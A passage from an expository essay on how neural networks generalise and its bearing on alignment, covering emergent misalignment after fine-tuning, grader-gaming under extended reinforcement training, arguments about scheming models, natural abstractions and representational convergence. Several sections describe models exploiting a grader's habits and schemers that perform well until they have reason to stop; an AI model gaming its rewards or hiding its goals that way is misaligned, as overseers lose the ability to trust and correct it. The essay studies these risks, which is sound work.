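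Earlier fine-tuning also matters. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), training a model on one task without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) made behaviours it later learned under other prompts spread more widely. Ranking rules by length without considering the model's history would miss this effect.

The effect may be partly predictable. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model's activations for each question before the harmful training explained 20–50% of the variation in how well the model behaved across questions afterwards. The training affected behaviour on some questions more than others, with harmlessness scores ranging from 73 to 99.

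Some results on this subject are fragile, however. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a small amount of harmless data can reverse the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found a very quick recovery, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers, so here too a superficial feature of the data affected what the models learned. When the lengths were equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

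Forcing a narrow solution can prevent a model from learning harmless tasks. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested a penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions close to the original model's. With this penalty, a model could learn algebra problems that used operators in their standard sense, but it could not learn three other levels of the same harmless task. Mixing in other training data did not cause this problem.

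These models gave bad answers openly, as their training data did, so none of them had to deceive anyone. The experiments support the idea that a broad tendency can be easier to learn than a narrow one. That is worrying when the training examples are bad, but it helps when they are good. For example, one commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that assistants trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages.

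### Could more training favour a more complicated proxy?

Marty and colleagues found that more data moved small image networks away from a simple proxy, but that still more data could move them towards a complicated one. Systems that learn from rewards could conceivably change in a similar way. Early in training, a model might rely on a crude strategy, such as writing long answers. With more training it might learn to do the task properly, and with even more it might learn the details of how the grader awards points.

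Suppose the grader makes mistakes, so that doing the task as intended earns the reward 95% of the time, while a rule based on the grader's habits always earns it. If that rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, the model would switch to it after about 35,000 examples, according to the crossover formula. If a better grader rewarded the intended behaviour 99% of the time, the switch would come after about 124,000. If this account is right, better grading and less training would both help to avoid the switch, and a model that looked good halfway through training might be worse at the end.

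This is only an analogy, because Marty and colleagues' networks learned from a fixed set of labels, whereas in reinforcement learning the examples change as the model's behaviour changes.

The analogy also fits following cues about grading better than it fits scheming. A model that follows these cues earns more reward than one that does the task as intended, so additional training can favour it. A schemer does no better in training than a model whose goal is the reward, and it may do slightly worse because it spends time on its plans. More data would not make training favour the schemer, though it might make a model knowledgeable enough to scheme.

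### Which versions survive?

The best-supported argument for concern is modest. When a proxy goal and the intended goal lead to the same behaviour throughout training, both earn the same reward, so the network's inductive biases determine which one it learns. The game-playing agents show that the result can be a competent system with the wrong goal. This argument doesn't require a universal measure of simplicity, but it also doesn't identify which proxy a given network will learn.

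The case for deception is weaker. It requires a system that plans ahead, has goals for what happens after training, and knows that training could change it. Even for such a system, a preference for simplicity adds little to the case, because the likely saving is small or unknown and the extra reasoning is a disadvantage. Carlsmith's hazy argument is still a reason to look for scheming, but it is too vague to support a figure such as 25% by itself. Carlsmith presents that figure as a personal judgement based partly on other considerations.

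People who aren't worried about proxy goals or deception can fairly reject any argument that treats all goals as equally likely. They can also point out that a small amount of well-chosen variety in the training data sometimes removes a proxy. But Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%, and the success of ordinary generalisation doesn't justify so low a number. A network that classifies digits by colour also generalises well to new images of the same kind. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that good performance often carries over to somewhat different test sets, but a schemer would also perform well on those until it had a reason to stop.

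For visible goals, experimenters could test the role of description length directly. They could train one set of CoinRun agents on levels where only reaching the right-hand end earns the reward, and another set on levels where only reaching the coin does. They could then measure how much training each goal takes to learn, and use the results to predict what share of levels must have a randomly placed coin before a new agent switches from the proxy to the coin. They couldn't run this test for a hidden long-term goal, because there is no training reward that only a schemer would earn.

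## Will compression lead networks to the concepts people use?

A preference for compact descriptions, which is a danger in the arguments about proxy goals, could also help. If the world has compact summaries that any efficient learner will find, networks and people should end up with many of the same concepts. Developers might then be able to locate a concept such as honesty inside a model and direct the model towards it, without defining it from scratch.

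### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. As *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes it, the hypothesis is that only a small amount of information about most systems matters far away from them, that human concepts typically summarize this information, and that a wide variety of learners will come to use roughly the same summaries.

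Wentworth's standard example, repeated in the research update *The Plan* (2025), is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so after a short time only the gas's total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box still help an observer predict anything. This follows from the physics of the gas, so it is as true for a superintelligence as for a person.

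The example supports the claim about the world, at least for gases, but it supports the claim about minds only for learners that must predict the gas's behavior and that find the best summary.

### What makes a latent natural?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of the hypothesis into mathematics. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. Suppose a tank of water is at either 20 °C or 30 °C, with equal probability. Ten cheap thermometers each show the correct one of these two values 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Split the readings into two batches of five, X₁ and X₂, and let Λ be the temperature. Λ is a natural latent over the two batches if it meets two conditions:

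- *Mediation:* once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. Formally, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy:* either batch is enough to work out Λ, at least approximately. Formally, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most some small number ε.

Mediation holds exactly here because the errors are independent. Redundancy depends on batch size. A single reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the temperature, while five leave 0.04.

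Now suppose Alice explains the readings by the temperature and Bob explains them with some complicated model of his own. They make the same predictions about the readings, and Bob's latent Λ′ also satisfies mediation. Anything that both batches reveal must then be contained in Λ′, because otherwise the batches would still be related once Λ′ was known. Wentworth and Lorell prove that

H(Λ | Λ′) ≤ 2ε

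so Bob's latent nearly determines Alice's. With five readings per batch, it leaves at most 0.09 bits of uncertainty about the temperature. With one reading per batch the limit is 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing, since the temperature has only 1 bit of entropy to begin with.

They also prove that no other kind of latent has this guarantee. Bob could use the first batch of readings as his latent, which satisfies mediation trivially. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from the first batch alone and, by the same argument, from the second batch alone.

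### What the theorem doesn't guarantee

The theorem shows that Bob's latent contains the temperature, but the latent may also contain much more, such as every reading in the first batch. A natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, much as a minimal sufficient representation is the smallest sufficient one. The proof doesn't require Bob to use the smallest latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to use it, but they offer this as an intuition. Trained networks often keep far more information than their task requires, so the intuition may not apply to them.

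The theorem also doesn't establish how hard it is to get Alice's latent out of Bob's. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that even an untrained language model's activations almost always determine every concept that one can compute from the prompt. Developers who want to find a concept inside a model therefore mainly need to know whether they can extract it easily. *The Plan* acknowledges that natural latents specify what information gets passed around, but provide much less detail about how to represent it.

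A trained network may also not meet the theorem's assumptions. An image classifier predicts labels and need not predict how one part of an image relates to another. Two networks that agree on their training data may disagree on other data. The theorem also requires Bob's latent to explain the whole relationship between the two observations, and the activations of a given layer may not do that.

A natural latent may not exist. In the coloured digits, for example, colour matches the label 90% of the time. If shape and colour are the two observations, an exactly redundant latent must be a function of shape alone and also of colour alone, and the two functions must always agree. Since every pairing of shape and colour occurs, only a constant meets this requirement, and a constant can't explain why shape and colour usually go together.

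If colour always matched the label, there would be an exact natural latent with one value for each label, and we could equally well call it "shape" or "colour". A network that used shape and a network that used colour would share this latent, so we could not use the theorem to tell them apart.

Finally, the theorem is about ideal Bayesian agents. A commenter on *The Plan* objects that real learners, including networks trained by gradient descent, search only a small neighbourhood of possible solutions at a time. They may therefore miss the most compact concept if they can't build it up gradually, as with parity functions.

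### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar claim based on measurements of real networks. It proposes that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. For example, a network trained only on images and one trained only on text should come to represent the same things as similar.

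Huh and colleagues suggest three causes for networks' representations becoming more alike. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Finally, simplicity bias should lead a large network to the simplest of the many solutions it could represent, and they hypothesise that this bias grows stronger as networks get bigger.

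Simplicity bias can only make networks converge if the same functions are simple for all of them. That may not be true across architectures, since LSTMs and transformers tended to learn opposite rules in Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiments. Even two networks that compute the same simple function can have very different internals, like the two that produced the same skull image. The argument for convergence is more convincing for networks of similar design, such as today's large transformers.

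Huh and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world. A learner has to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs chosen at random. The best representation for this task gives observations a and b the similarity

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If every event in the world produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either, these probabilities are the same for images as for captions. The two learners therefore end up with the same similarities. Real captions aren't like this, since "a dog on a beach" fits countless photographs.

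### How similar are the representations?

Huh and colleagues compared an image network with a language model using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, they found the 10 other pictures that the image network represented most similarly to the picture, and the 10 other captions that the language model represented most similarly to the caption. The score is the share of these neighbours that match, averaged over the pairs. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01, and identical ones 1.

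Better language models had higher scores, but the highest were only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or mostly disagreement. The evidence was stronger within a single kind of data. Among 78 image networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented images more similarly to each other than weaker ones did.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that network size can inflate some of these scores. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities across the inputs. For two unrelated representations with d dimensions, measured on n inputs, its score is of the order of d/n instead of zero, so wider networks look more alike. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have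 more pairs, which can raise the best score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had the wrong one, and repeating the whole procedure many times. They counted only similarity above a threshold τ that shuffled data rarely exceed:

corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ

For example, a score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement of inputs, and describe this as refining the original hypothesis.

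In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) dispute even the agreement about neighbours. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the few other vehicles in the set. With millions, the image network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased the set to 15 million pairs, the score for the 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on sets of 1 million and 15 million, so large sets don't make agreement impossible.

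Agreement between images and text remained stable when the number of neighbours stayed at 1% of all the pairs as the set grew. The earlier studies used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues argue that those studies measured agreement about broad categories. They also found that recent language models do not continue the original upward trend when ranked by their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

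Short captions could explain some of the disagreement, because a caption that doesn't mention the pose can't help a language model match it. Koepke and colleagues tested this with detailed captions for photographs from ImageNet. Agreement improved as captions lengthened, up to 100–250 words, but stayed below the agreement between two image networks. The gap was similar for coarse and fine distinctions. Agreement between class averages reached about 84% of the level for two image networks, and agreement about the order of similarities within a class reached 77–85%.

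High similarity between networks may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA score of 0.864 between language models with random weights but 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to their shared architecture. Among trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and didn't extend to how the models reasoned about it.

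People who expect networks to learn human concepts can reply that every re-measurement has still found some convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but also says that researchers disagree about what the representations are converging to. The evidence supports shared broad categories, but it is much weaker for the finer distinctions needed to find an exact concept.

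### Do language models group things as people do?

Two models could agree with each other and still differ from people. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models directly with human categories in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They digitised three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, in which people had judged how well items fitted categories such as furniture and birds. Together, the studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models ranged from old word vectors to language models with 72 billion weights.

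The researchers extracted each model's activations for the items and grouped them with k-means, a standard method for finding compact clusters. They scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

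The models captured *typicality*, which is how good an example of its category an item is, less well. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's activations were to those for the category's name, and compared this with human typicality ratings. For most models, the rank correlation was below 0.2. The layers that separated the categories best were generally worse at capturing typicality than the models' input layers. This is evidence that the activations differ from people's judgments of typicality, though a model might still rank birds correctly if asked.

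Shani and colleagues also compared how efficient the two sets of categories were, using a measure based on the information bottleneck:

L = I(X;C) + β × D

Here X is the item and C is its category, so I(X;C) is the number of bits of information you gain about an item's identity by knowing its category. D is the average squared distance between an item's activations and the centre of its category. Shani and colleagues set β to 1. Lower values of the objective are better, and the models' clusters always had lower values than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude from this that models compress aggressively while people keep a richer structure.

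But this comparison is biased towards the models' clusters. Suppose a model represents each of four animals by one number that mostly reflects whether the animal flies: robin 0, bat 1, penguin 4 and mouse 5.

| Grouping | I(X;C) | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and mammals | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| The model's clusters: robin and bat, penguin and mouse | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Both groupings give 1 bit of information about the animal. The model's clusters have a lower D because k-means selected them to make D small, using the same numbers the researchers then used to calculate D. Human categories would probably have a higher D even if people compressed just as aggressively but used a different measure of similarity. A fairer test would also calculate D from people's own judgements of how similar the items are.

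The result therefore shows that a compact grouping for a model can differ from a compact grouping for a person, not that models compress more than people do. The groupings can differ because compactness depends on which differences the learner treats as large. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between a model's value of L and its score on a test of general knowledge, so compactness wasn't a sign of ability.

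### Sharing a concept and relying on it

Even if a network had exactly the concepts people have, it might rely on the wrong ones. For example, people have concepts of both colour and shape, and a network may represent both but still classify the coloured digits by colour.

Two networks can have compatible representations and still rely on different features, as model stitching illustrates. In this method, researchers join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another by training a small connecting layer. If the combined network performs well, they often conclude that the two networks represent similar information. But Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched together networks with very different biases. They also stitched clustered random noise into networks trained on images.

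The coloured digits suggest how this can happen. If colour always matches the label, the early layers of a network that relies on colour produce one cluster of activations for each label, and so do those of a network that relies on shape. The connecting layer only has to map the first network's pair of clusters onto the second's. The stitched network then classifies every ordinary image correctly, although its early layers pass on only colour and its late layers came from the network that relied on shape. Reversing the colours would reveal the problem. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* proposes a version of stitching that accounts for which input changes each network ignores.

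*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the corresponding philosophical objection to the Platonic hypothesis, that a similarity score may reflect a spurious correlation, so researchers also need to know what a representation does in the whole system. In Kirichenko and colleagues' bird classifiers, for example, retraining only the last layer changed how much the classifiers relied on the background.

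Those classifiers also give the best reason for optimism, because they already had the right concept and only the output had to change. Similarly, in Wentworth's alignment plan, researchers would look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target, then redirect its search for plans towards that target. This doesn't require the AI to have relied on the right concept beforehand. Broad training might also help, because a proxy that works for one task often fails on others, although Huh and colleagues accept that specialised systems may still use shortcuts.

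A sceptic could reply that someone still has to pick out the right concept, and that a proxy for it may be just as natural. Kirichenko and colleagues could pick out the right one because they had pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds and knew that the label should depend on the bird. The task would be harder for developers who want a model to aim at what is good for people. A model that predicts human writing well would probably also have a concept of what people approve of. The two usually coincide, both are useful for prediction, and people have both concepts. To separate them, developers would need cases where people approve of something that is bad for them, labelled by someone who can tell that it is bad.

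Concepts about values may also be the ones models are least likely to share. Another commenter on *The Plan* argues that love and humour, unlike the temperature of a gas, depend on how human minds are built, and that the way our values would change on reflection probably does too. If so, a model might learn to predict how people use these words without having a concept that would guide it correctly in new situations.

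Shared concepts would therefore help developers correct a network more than predict what it will do. Developers could name the concept they want the network to use, but the network might still rely on a proxy that is also a concept people use.
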